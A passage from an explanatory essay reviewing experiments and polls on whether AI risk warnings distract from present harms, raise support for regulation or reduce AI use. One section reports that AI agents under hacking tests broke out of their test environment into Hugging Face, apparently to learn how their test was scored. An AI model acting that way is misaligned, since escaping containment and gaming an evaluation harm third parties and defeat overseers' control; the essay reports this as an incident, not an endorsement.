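Only about 7 percent of everyone in the follow-up survey rejected the statement because they thought AI would not cause extinction. About 11 percent objected that other problems mattered more, and many of them mentioned nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. Among those who disagreed with the statement, younger people gave this reason more often than older ones (43 percent against 28 percent). The comparison with nuclear war may therefore have lost the statement some support among people who would have accepted a plainer warning. However, people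 do not always know why they hold an opinion, and they may think of the reasons they give afterwards.

These figures show how the public first received the statement, but they are a poor guide to opinion now. ChatGPT was six months old, and many respondents were probably considering the idea for the first time.

### Three experiments on distraction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, reports three survey experiments testing whether a warning about extinction makes people worry less about other harms, which a poll cannot show. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans in June, with nobody taking part twice.

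Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned the participants to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a possible catastrophe for humanity, another about present dangers such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style.

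Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Study 1 asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome, which the researchers call "capability". They later suspected that this question mixed up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so Study 2 instead asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. Study 3 asked all three questions.

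Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data. A P-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. With 69 tests, chance alone would produce about three or four values below 0.05, so they also calculated stricter P-values that correct for the number of tests. The table shows how the headlines about catastrophe changed the ratings.

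| What participants rated | Study and scale | Change in points | P-value before correction | P-value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.01 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
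| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from immediate risks, ratings of those risks should have fallen. The ratings rose in six of the table's seven rows on immediate risks, though only the rise in Study 1 remains significant after the correction. In Study 3, participants also rated immediate risks well above existential ones on both capability and likelihood.

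The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, where people who had read about catastrophe thought that present harms would matter less if they occurred. Its corrected P-value is 0.051, too close to the usual threshold of 0.05 to dismiss the result on that basis. The better reason to doubt it is that more people answered the same question in Study 3, and the result was a small rise. Judging from its P-value, the Study 3 result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2. But half the participants in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so the fall may have been real in Britain.

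The question about impact may also be a poor measure. Participants in Study 3 rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones, which is strange if they were picturing the end of humanity. They may have marked anything serious near the top of the scale.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes cautiously concludes that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The experiments support this well for people who have just read five headlines, but they are less informative about the effects of years of coverage. Participants in the control group had already lived through 2023, so if the extinction debate had dulled concern about present harms, it would have done so equally in every group, and comparing the groups would not have revealed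 it.

Participants can also give every danger a nine without having to choose between them, while a legislature that spends a week on one bill can't spend that week on another. The first two studies did ask participants to rank outcomes, which forces a choice, but the published argument relies on the ratings.

### Governments and funders

The charge of distraction was always partly about institutions, and the evidence about institutions consists of individual cases. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* notes that a 2016 US government document and a 2021 European Commission document listed no risk of societal collapse from AI. In September 2023, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the wording of the extinction statement in a speech and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that large AI companies had accepted in the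 United States. AlgorithmWatch adds that she later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

The sequence suggests that the statement reached people in power, but it is weak evidence of distraction. AI changed a great deal between 2021 and 2023, which could explain why officials added a new risk to their lists. They could do that without dropping any other risk, and a politician can have many reasons to weaken a law.

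Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 fits the critics' account better. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers replied that other international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. This division of work is reasonable if ministers give the other processes as much attention, which is less likely while a summit is under way.

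By contrast, President Biden's executive order on AI, issued a few days before the summit, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangers from advanced models. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, had warned that talk of hypothetical harms shifts resources and legislative attention. She nonetheless called the order "quite comprehensive".

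Work on present harms also continued to receive money. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's group $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. Foundations plan grants months in advance, so some of these decisions may have been made before the statement. No one can know how much these groups would have received without the talk of extinction.

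Narayanan had criticised the statement the day after it appeared. When Hoes and Gilardi published their study, he wrote that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the opinions of individuals, which the study measured, from the influence of rival coalitions on policy, and thought that the feared distraction had occurred in neither. He also thought that campaigners on present harms and on catastrophic ones had often helped each other, despite their reluctance to work together. His judgement carries some weight because it goes against his earlier position, but it is still one observer's interpretation of American politics.

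### "Big bang, low bar"

Extinction warnings may not deserve the attention they get, even if they take none from other issues. Price addresses this in his reply to *Nature*, using an argument he first made with the historian Matthew Connelly in *Nature and the Machines* (2023). Both had a professional interest in the subject, since Connelly was then director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Price was its former academic director.

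Their rule is that the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price suggests the slogan "big bang, low bar" and hopes it will become as familiar as "correlation is not causation". The rule follows from comparing the harm each kind of error does. A hospital that sends home a patient with a heart attack may lose a life, while a needless test does little harm, so emergency departments test many healthy people with chest pain. Criminal courts treat convicting the innocent as worse than acquitting the guilty, so they put the burden of proof on the prosecution. Price argues that with extinction, dismissing a real danger is by far the worse error, so the burden falls on whoever wants to set the danger aside.

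He illustrates this with the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at its booster rocket supplier argued for hours that the cold would make the rubber seals fail. NASA officials were scornful, and one asked whether he should wait until April. The supplier's managers then overruled their engineers. The seals failed and all seven crew members died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe per launch, but its engineers put the real risk nearer 1 in 100.

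Price takes commercial aviation's rate of serious accidents, roughly one per 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk to the species from AI. He does not claim to know the actual risk, but he objects that *Nature*'s editors could not have known it either, and certainly not confidently enough to dismiss the fears of leading AI scientists.

One objection is that engineers could calculate the risk to *Challenger*, while nobody can calculate the risk of extinction from AI. Price answers that the engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and that decision-makers often have to work with rough and disputed expert estimates. This is right, but it leaves out that the engineers had designed the part they were worried about. Price admits that their expertise was exceptionally clear-cut, and that AI scientists are warning about machines that do not yet exist.

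The more serious objection is that the rule would forbid almost anything. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger threatens a harm so enormous that even a minute chance of it seems to justify handing over your wallet. Suppose, using Price's numbers, that a risk of 1 in 100,000 is acceptable when seven lives are at stake. Eight billion lives are about 1.14 billion times as many, so to keep the expected number of deaths the same, the acceptable risk falls to about 1 in 114 trillion. Nobody could show that a new vaccine or a new kind of power station is that safe.

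Price replies that any practical use of the rule has to depend on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, which excludes the stranger. Price also replies that the objection concerns tiny probabilities, whereas those that AI experts offer are "very far from tiny". Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median estimate was a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. At 5 percent, the case for taking the risk seriously doesn't depend on figures in the trillions.

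The second answer is only as reliable as the estimates, which rest on judgement, and Price acknowledges that there are major figures on both sides. But doubting the 5 percent estimate is not enough to justify ignoring the danger. Even if the experts have exaggerated the risk a thousandfold, it is still 1 in 20,000, which is 500 times the limit Price takes from aviation.

Price could also have made more of the difference between investigating a danger and forbidding the activity that might cause it. Hospitals give many people a heart test but operate on few of them. It is reasonable to require little evidence for research, monitoring and a public hearing, because they do little harm if the danger turns out to be imaginary. A ban should need much stronger evidence, because it could deprive people of a great deal, including treatments and other benefits that AI might have brought. Price's slogan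 is about taking a risk seriously, which requires only the weaker evidence. His comparison with aviation is about how much risk to accept before going ahead, and when the rule is used for that decision, it comes close to forbidding everything.

If the argument is only about what deserves a hearing, it defeats *Nature*'s demand that people stop talking about extinction. It is weaker against Hanna and Bender's view that regulators should deal with wrongful arrests first. A grave danger can deserve attention without deserving most of it, and the value of a warning depends on whether it changes the outcome as well as on the size of the danger. Price would rather not rank the two concerns. Like Brauner and Chan (2023) in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, he thinks people should discuss both. He wants the same community to work on them because the same laws will have to cover them. As an example of how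 the two can be connected, he and Connelly say that if algorithms that keep people hooked on their phones are worsening a mental health crisis, they also leave society less able to cope with every other threat.

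## Which warnings raise support for regulation

If users cannot avoid a danger by themselves, a warning has to build support for caution, which means public or political backing for rules, testing, pauses or other limits on AI. The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's study made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, but someone can think AI is dangerous and still not want a law about it. Other studies asked people what they wanted done, or what would move them to act.

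Most American voters already say they want limits on AI. In May 2026, 40 percent of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the government to address AI regulation, and another 37 percent called it very urgent (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026). In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters by an advocacy group, 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, including 83 percent of Republicans and 88 percent of Democrats. These figures probably overstate support, because it is easy to agree with a safeguard in a poll. Still, agreement is high enough that a warning has little room to raise it. Warnings may achieve more by getting people to act on a view they already hold.

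Some of the most striking results come from tests without a control group. Georgiadis (2023), in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, showed 500 people articles or videos about AI and extinction. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. In a pilot experiment described in *Effective AI Outreach*, 80 percent of participants said that about three minutes with material on catastrophic risks had made them more supportive of federal rules. But people who answer the same question twice within minutes, or report how their own views changed, can easily guess what the researcher hopes to hear. Experiments with a control group avoid much of this problem and show smaller effects on support for regulation.

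### What a warning adds

In May 2024, researchers surveyed 3,165 American adults, some of whom first read one of two mock news articles of about 400 words. One described how AI could improve jobs, health care, public safety, education and daily life. The other described what could go wrong in the same areas, such as students no longer learning to write. The control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales.

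People who had read the article about AI's risks rated the importance of federal regulation 0.21 points higher than the control group did. Their support for developing AI further was 0.67 points lower, a difference about three times as large. The researchers give identical figures for whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one set may be a copying error. As with the FDA's antidepressant warnings, the effect spread beyond the subject of the warning, and readers also became more inclined to think that science replaces old problems with new ones. The article about benefits raised support for AI's development but did not reduce the demand for regulation.

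All these comparisons with the control group could be biased, because the researchers dropped anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. This may be why 1,330 people remained in the control group but only 829 and 877 in the other two. The groups may therefore differ despite random assignment, since people who skim may have different views on regulation.

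Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran a larger experiment in October and early November 2024, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Everyone outside the control group read a statement by a fictitious politician about the economic effects of AI and automation. The optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised to do both. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue.

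In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition on the subject. The table shows how much each statement changed these figures, in percentage points, and how it changed the share of people who mentioned job losses when giving their reasons.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses | Willing to sign a petition |
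|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention from 64 to about 71 percent, or by about 0.14 standard deviations. In the American experiment, the rise of 0.21 points was roughly 0.12 standard deviations, estimated from the P-value and group sizes. Both effects are small, but a shift of nearly seven percentage points could decide a close legislative vote or referendum if it lasted until the vote.

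The pessimistic statement persuaded more people that AI called for intervention, but mostly did not steer them towards particular policies. Participants could choose as many policies as they liked from a list of nine. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution, education and curbs on big technology companies, though some of these rises were only marginally significant. The clearest exception was a tax on firms that use robots, which readers of the pessimistic statement supported more than readers of the optimistic one.

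The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of the promise to protect workers. The pessimistic politician predicted job losses and made that promise in the same message, so the promise may explain part of the effect.

### Fear and faith in the remedy

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade by describing a threat. It gives people a reason to want protection, but they may doubt that any exists. A warning's effect on support for regulation should depend partly on perceived efficacy, the belief that a proposed remedy would work. Frightened people who think regulation would work have an obvious reason to support it, while people who are equally frightened but think it is hopeless may prefer not to think about the threat.

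Johanna Roniger examined both in a 2023 master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that future AI systems might cause a catastrophe, either through misuse by criminals or hostile governments or by escaping human control. The fear article described only the risks. The hope article emphasised promising work on reducing them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

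The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article. Among those who read the fear article, 9 percent gave existential risk the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group, and they were a third as likely as the control group to give it the lowest. The fear article also raised support the most for a proposed six-month pause in developing certain kinds of AI. People who felt afraid while reading tended to support the pause, and those who felt hopeful tended not to.

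Roniger also asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the FDA regulates medicines. All three articles significantly raised support for it. Support was highest after the hope article, but the articles did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that hope works better than fear. An auto-generated summary beneath Roniger's online account of the study still credits the hopeful appeal with "greater support for AI regulation".

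The hope article did as well as the others even though it frightened people less. One possible reason, from Roniger's analysis, is that its readers had more faith that regulation would work and found the article more credible. Both beliefs were associated with support for the agency, as was fear. Support for a pause may depend less on such faith, because someone who wants a danger stopped can back a pause without trusting a new agency to be competent.

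The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the comparison between the articles, because Roniger assigned the articles at random but could only ask participants how afraid they felt and whether they thought regulation would work. People who already favoured regulation probably also thought it would work. She wrote the articles herself, one for each tone, and acknowledges that they differ in more than emotion. She calls the work "highly imperfect" and says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, struggled to choose her statistical methods and finds it hard to offer solid recommendations.

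Even so, a more frightening warning may not be enough to raise support for regulation. Republicans in her study saw more risk from AI than others did but were less willing to regulate it. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of survey answers about European rules, suggests a possible reason. Interest in AI and searching for information were associated with knowing about EU rules, but neither led directly to support for legal requirements. That support depended largely on whether people thought existing rules went far enough. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a warning could win more support by explaining what current law fails to cover than by making the danger sound worse.

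### From opinion to signature

Battiston and colleagues also offered participants three real Change.org petitions, which called for promoting AI, protecting workers from it, or both. The pessimistic statement made people want politicians to act but did not make them more willing to sign. The optimistic and balanced statements made them less willing, mainly among people who had no clear view beforehand of AI's effects on work. The study's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, fits the results for those two statements but not for the pessimistic one, which is the closest of the three to a warning.

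About 43 percent of all participants said they would sign a petition, but about 3 percent did. Part of the gap arose because the polling company made the researchers put the link on the last screen, well after the question. Of those who signed, 52 percent chose the balanced petition, 36 percent the pessimistic one and 12 percent the optimistic one. The researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so they could not tell whether the warning changed what people did.

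The change in opinion did not last either. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, they found no remaining difference between the groups in demand for intervention. Donald Trump had won the US election in the meantime and the German government had fallen, which gave people other things to think about. The second survey was also about a quarter the size of the first, so it could have missed a small lasting effect. Still, the effect of reading a single statement once seems to wear off before most legislatures could pass a law. Repeated warnings might have a longer effect, but none of these experiments tested them.

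### Extinction, jobs or children

Campaigners disagree about which dangers to name. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction is a poor subject for mobilising the public and that campaigns should begin with harms closer to people's everyday lives. They reason that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and have never experienced anything like an AI takeover.

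A study in October 2025 tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

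This method produces a clear ranking because respondents cannot give every message the highest rating. But the study had no control group and did not ask about any policy, so it cannot show whether the lowest-ranked message raises support for regulation, lowers it or has no effect. Roniger's articles were all about catastrophe, and all raised support for a regulator.

Some of the paper's claims also go further than its results. The summary calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the paper's own breakdown it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Concreteness cannot fully explain the results either, because messages about weapons of mass destruction scored better than those about inequality and mental health, even though an AI-assisted attack with such weapons has not happened yet and chatbots have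 already been blamed for harming people's mental health. Wording matters too, since a single unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. With only three messages on each theme, different sentences about extinction might have done better or worse.

Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups also cast doubt on whether warnings about jobs raise support for regulation. Participants cared a great deal about losing their jobs, but they rarely saw it as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This fits Battiston and colleagues' finding that a warning about jobs did not make more people willing to sign.

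The Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, wrote the paper with Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They have an interest in finding a message that works and in telling other campaigners that they have found one. They have less reason to play down the risk of extinction, which they take seriously themselves. They hope that nearer harms will lead the public to demand rules, such as testing before release and independent audits, and that these rules will later help prevent catastrophes. They admit that this may not happen and that they have no direct experimental evidence for their psychological explanations.

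A British trial found similar results for extinction but less similar results for jobs. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, reports that in March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. On the trial's index, environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, a far higher share than in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues.

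Extinction warnings ranked last in two tests in two countries, which is reasonable evidence that they are a weak way to get the general public to act. The tests differ on which warning should replace them. The essay suggests that people act on harms that are local and that they can fight. In a small Pennsylvania town, for example, a petition with more than 1,800 signatures stopped a data centre, while the largest protest by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people in London. The numbers are hard to compare because marching takes more effort than signing. But people in the town had good reason to expect their signatures to help, an expectation known as perceived efficacy, since local officials can refuse a building project.

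Lawmakers may respond differently from the public. According to the same essay, three people at ControlAI, a campaign group, used the argument about catastrophic risk to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. The parliamentarians may have found the argument convincing, or they may have agreed because they had little to lose. In either case, the argument may be useful in briefings for lawmakers even if it makes a poor petition slogan.

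### Company heads and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke out of a closed test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. About 700 agents joined the attack, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how their test was scored, as the independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026).

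*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of focus groups in which the research firm Engagious tested warnings about AI. Engagious held them in late July and mid-August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about each passage of a script as they follow it.

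The script for the July groups argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with a simple account of the break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says participants no longer treated talk of future dangers as fearmongering.

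These results are only weak evidence of the break-in's effect. Engagious gives no sample sizes, focus groups are small, and the participants were not a random sample of the population. The script also changed in other ways between the rounds. The August version added an acknowledgement that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and replaced a claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the more popular claim that AI is dehumanising. News coverage of AI may also have changed the public mood. To isolate the effect of the break-in, a researcher would have to show each version to a different randomly assigned group in the same week, with nothing else changed.

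The result is still plausible, because a participant who hears that Altman is worried has to trust his judgement, whereas the break-in is an event that reporters and investigators can check. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes a study in which every story about AI harm raised concern, but stories about identifiable people raised it more than statistics did, apparently because they were more vivid. The study did not measure support for any policy.

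A vivid warning can mislead people about which risk it demonstrates. The account of the break-in reminded participants of *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but the agents were trying to find out how a test worked, not to kill people. The break-in is good evidence that AI agents can escape a test environment and do things their developer did not intend, but much weaker evidence about how likely extinction is. An audience thinking of killer robots may not notice the difference.

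The groups also supported six specific measures, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents, and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. In July, they did so whether or not they feared a catastrophe. People therefore did not need the warning about catastrophe to agree with the policies, as the high support in opinion polls would suggest. The warning might still affect how much people care whether the policies become law, but that is harder to learn from a focus group.

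### How a warning can weaken support

In the three experiments with a control group, no warning left support for regulation lower than in the control group. The closest result to a backfire came from the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, where a balanced statement, half of it a warning, made people less willing to sign a petition. The statement also raised demand for intervention, so it did not turn people against regulation. A warning may still fail to win support for caution, or even reduce it, because people disbelieve it, feel helpless or distrust whoever gives it.

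Disbelief has the most evidence behind it. Roniger found that people considered the fear article less credible than the others and that this weakened its effect on perceived risk, though it still raised perceived risk the most. The conservatives in the July focus groups, who heard only that important people were worried, apparently discounted the warning much more than Roniger's readers did.

There is much less evidence of helplessness. Someone who believes AI will do its damage regardless of the law has no reason to support one, and FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm. The institute drew on interviews, group discussions and survey experiments with 8,255 Americans, according to its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). Roniger's results on perceived efficacy are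 consistent with this advice. But in the Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), a survey by the group behind the 2023 pause letter, Americans tended to see advanced AI as inevitable and still wanted to restrain it. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove it safe.

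People may be unsure that AI rules will work. Some liberals in the August focus groups expected companies to flout them or officials to enforce them badly, and one woman asked who was "regulating the regulators". Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy and responded better to specific measures than to "more regulation". For both groups, a warning that names a particular safeguard and who would enforce it seems more likely to raise support than a general call for action.

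It is harder to tell whether people distrust the messenger or disbelieve the warning. Conservatives may have rejected the July script because they distrusted the three company heads, or because a list of worried executives is weak evidence whoever they are. Engagious changed both the messenger and the evidence, so its results can't show which explanation is right. In the experiment on AI's environmental effects, a scientist and a journalist got similar results with the message, but neither was selling AI.

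Distrust of AI companies may also raise support for regulating them. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), an analysis of American survey data, found that support for slowing or banning AI was higher among people who trusted government and lower among people who trusted AI companies. These are correlations, so they do not show that losing trust in a company makes anyone favour a law. But someone who dismisses Altman's warning as salesmanship may still want his industry regulated because they distrust it.

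## Whether warnings reduce the use of AI

Health records showed that fewer people took antidepressants after the FDA's warnings. Researchers studying AI have mostly had to ask people about their plans instead. In two experiments, one about AI's electricity use and one about AI replacing workers, people who were warned planned to use AI less than the control group did. It is less clear how many of them carried out those plans. In US surveys, the share of adults who use ChatGPT has more than doubled since 2023, although about half of adults are more concerned than excited about AI.

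### A warning about electricity

Brodeur and colleagues divided their 2,142 American participants into five groups of about 430. Two groups read a warning about AI's electricity use, two read about the energy AI could save, and the control group read nothing. The warning groups read that if Google used AI in every search, it would consume as much electricity in a year as Ireland, and that AI worldwide might come to need as much as the Netherlands, Argentina or Sweden. The groups given the positive message read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8 percent by 2050, and by 40 percent if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power.

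Participants then answered questions on scales from −100 to +100. The table shows the control group's averages and how much each message changed them, with P-values in brackets. For appliances, a positive number means a preference for the AI version over the traditional one.

| What participants rated | Control group | Change after the warning | Change after the positive message |
|---|---|---|---|
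| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | +41.7 | +5.4 (0.053) | −4.2 (0.14) |
| Expected change in own chatbot use over six months | +25.9 | −9.3 (below 0.001) | −0.6 (0.77) |
| Likelihood of buying a chatbot subscription | −47.3 | −4.1 (0.23) | +8.0 (0.02) |
| AI thermostat | −19.6 | +2.3 (0.56) | +11.2 (0.004) |
| AI fridge | −36.1 | −4.2 (0.26) | +12.3 (0.001) |
| AI washing machine | −30.6 | −6.9 (0.07) | +9.5 (0.01) |
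| AI security camera | −7.9 | −1.0 (0.81) | +6.2 (0.13) |

The warning raised support for regulation by 5.4 points and lowered the expected change in chatbot use by 9.3. On average, both groups still expected to use chatbots more in six months' time, but the increase was about +17 among people who read the warning, roughly a third smaller than the control group's +26 or so.

The evidence that the warning reduced planned use is stronger than the evidence that it raised support for regulation. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted the direction of their main effects, so they used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. The rise in support has a P-value of 0.027 on that test. On the usual two-sided test it is 0.053, and without the researchers' adjustments for age, previous AI use and other characteristics it is 0.10. The fall in planned use shrinks to 6.8 points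 without the adjustments but is still significant. Judging from the standard errors and group sizes, the warning lowered planned use by about 0.2 standard deviations and raised support for regulation by about 0.1.

A warning about AI's electricity use can still be a good one, because people add to that use whenever they use a chatbot. Someone who uses chatbots less reduces the harm a little but gives up some of the benefit. A warning about extinction that had the same two effects would be harder to defend.

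The participants were also unusually keen on AI. Brodeur and colleagues recruited them through the website Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The average participant used chatbots more than once or twice a week, and nearly a fifth paid for a subscription. Participants answered minutes after reading how much electricity ChatGPT consumes, when they may have felt awkward saying they planned to use it more.

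### Thermostats and chatbots

Brodeur and colleagues conclude from their results on thermostats that "optimism sells, but pessimism does not deter adoption". The results support this well for thermostats. The warning moved preferences 2.3 points towards the AI version, and the margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 5 points, which would still be a small effect.

As a general statement about AI, the summary conflicts with the study's own result on chatbots. A test of whether pessimism deters adoption should ask about the product that the pessimistic message concerns. The warning named ChatGPT and described the electricity that AI searches would need, but it did not mention thermostats. People who read it planned to use chatbots less than the control group did, so by this test pessimism did deter adoption.

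The experiment did not show that the warning affected preferences for other appliances, interest in buying a subscription, or cancellations, but it did not rule out moderate effects. After the warning, preferences for AI washing machines fell by 6.9 points, with a margin of error ranging from no change to a fall of about 14 points. Interest in buying a subscription may also have fallen by as much as 11 points. Only 397 participants had a subscription they could cancel, which is too few to show whether the warning made cancellation more likely.

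The thermostat result is evidence against a wide spillover like the one that followed the FDA's antidepressant warnings, at least for purchases. The warning did affect more general opinions. People who read it rated AI's likely effect on humanity 10.5 points lower than the control group did, although they had read only about electricity.

The positive message increased interest in AI thermostats, fridges, washing machines and chatbot subscriptions, but it did not make people expect to use chatbots more. The message was mainly about buildings, so its effect on appliances is easy to understand, but its effect on subscriptions is harder to explain. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people group very different products together as "AI", but if so, the warning about ChatGPT should also have reduced interest in AI thermostats.

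### Managers who hear that AI replaces workers

A warning about jobs had a larger effect on people who choose tools for others. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) reports a November 2025 experiment with about 2,000 managers, half in the United States and half in Britain. They ranged from first-line supervisors to senior leaders, and each supervised at least one employee.

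The researchers randomly assigned each manager to one of three videos, all about two minutes long and with the same narrator. One summarised evidence that AI can replace workers, including its early effects on employment. Another summarised evidence that AI makes workers more productive. The control group watched a video of neutral facts about AI companies, such as where they are headquartered. In a pilot, the control video covered the history of AI, but the researchers replaced it in case that history changed managers' views of what AI could do.

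Managers then said how likely they were to start using new AI tools in their teams, expand current use, reduce it or stop it. They also said whether they would argue for more or less AI within their organisation. The researchers combined the answers into an adoption index and an advocacy index.

The video about replacing workers lowered intended adoption by 0.40 standard deviations and intended advocacy by 0.44. About two in three managers who watched it scored below the control group's average on these measures, compared with about half of the control group. The video about productivity had no significant effect on average, probably because over 70 percent of managers already had a positive view of AI. About three-quarters also said their teams used it at least weekly. Among managers whose teams used AI little, the productivity video raised intended advocacy by about 0.2 standard deviations.

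These effects on adoption are about three times as large as the effect of Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement on demand for political intervention (0.14 standard deviations). The comparison is rough because the audiences, messages and questions differed. Merritt and colleagues did not ask about regulation, so their experiment measures how much a warning about jobs may reduce adoption, but not whether it may also increase support for caution.

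To find out why the managers became more reluctant, the researchers also asked them about AI's benefits and risks. They estimated the video's effect on intended adoption, then estimated it again while holding those beliefs constant. Lower expectations of AI's benefits accounted for nearly 40 percent of the original effect, and greater concern about its risks for about another 30 percent. For the effect on advocacy, each share was around 40 percent. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers randomly assigned the videos and not the beliefs. A manager who had just decided against AI might play down its benefits to justify the decision.

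The managers' plans for staff numbers also fell, by 0.2 standard deviations, most clearly in the United States. This is hard to explain if they saw AI mainly as a cheap substitute for workers, because news that it could replace people should then have encouraged them to buy more AI while hiring fewer people. Beliefs about AI's benefits and risks explain little of the fall. Merritt and colleagues suspect that the video made managers uncertain in general, so they put off decisions of every kind. The pullback from AI was also stronger among managers who had been planning to hire, which fits that idea.

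If managers act on such plans, a warning about lost jobs could itself lead some people to lose their jobs. That loss would be missing from the simple sum for judging warnings, which counts only the benefits of AI that people forgo.

### Why one manager may matter more than one user

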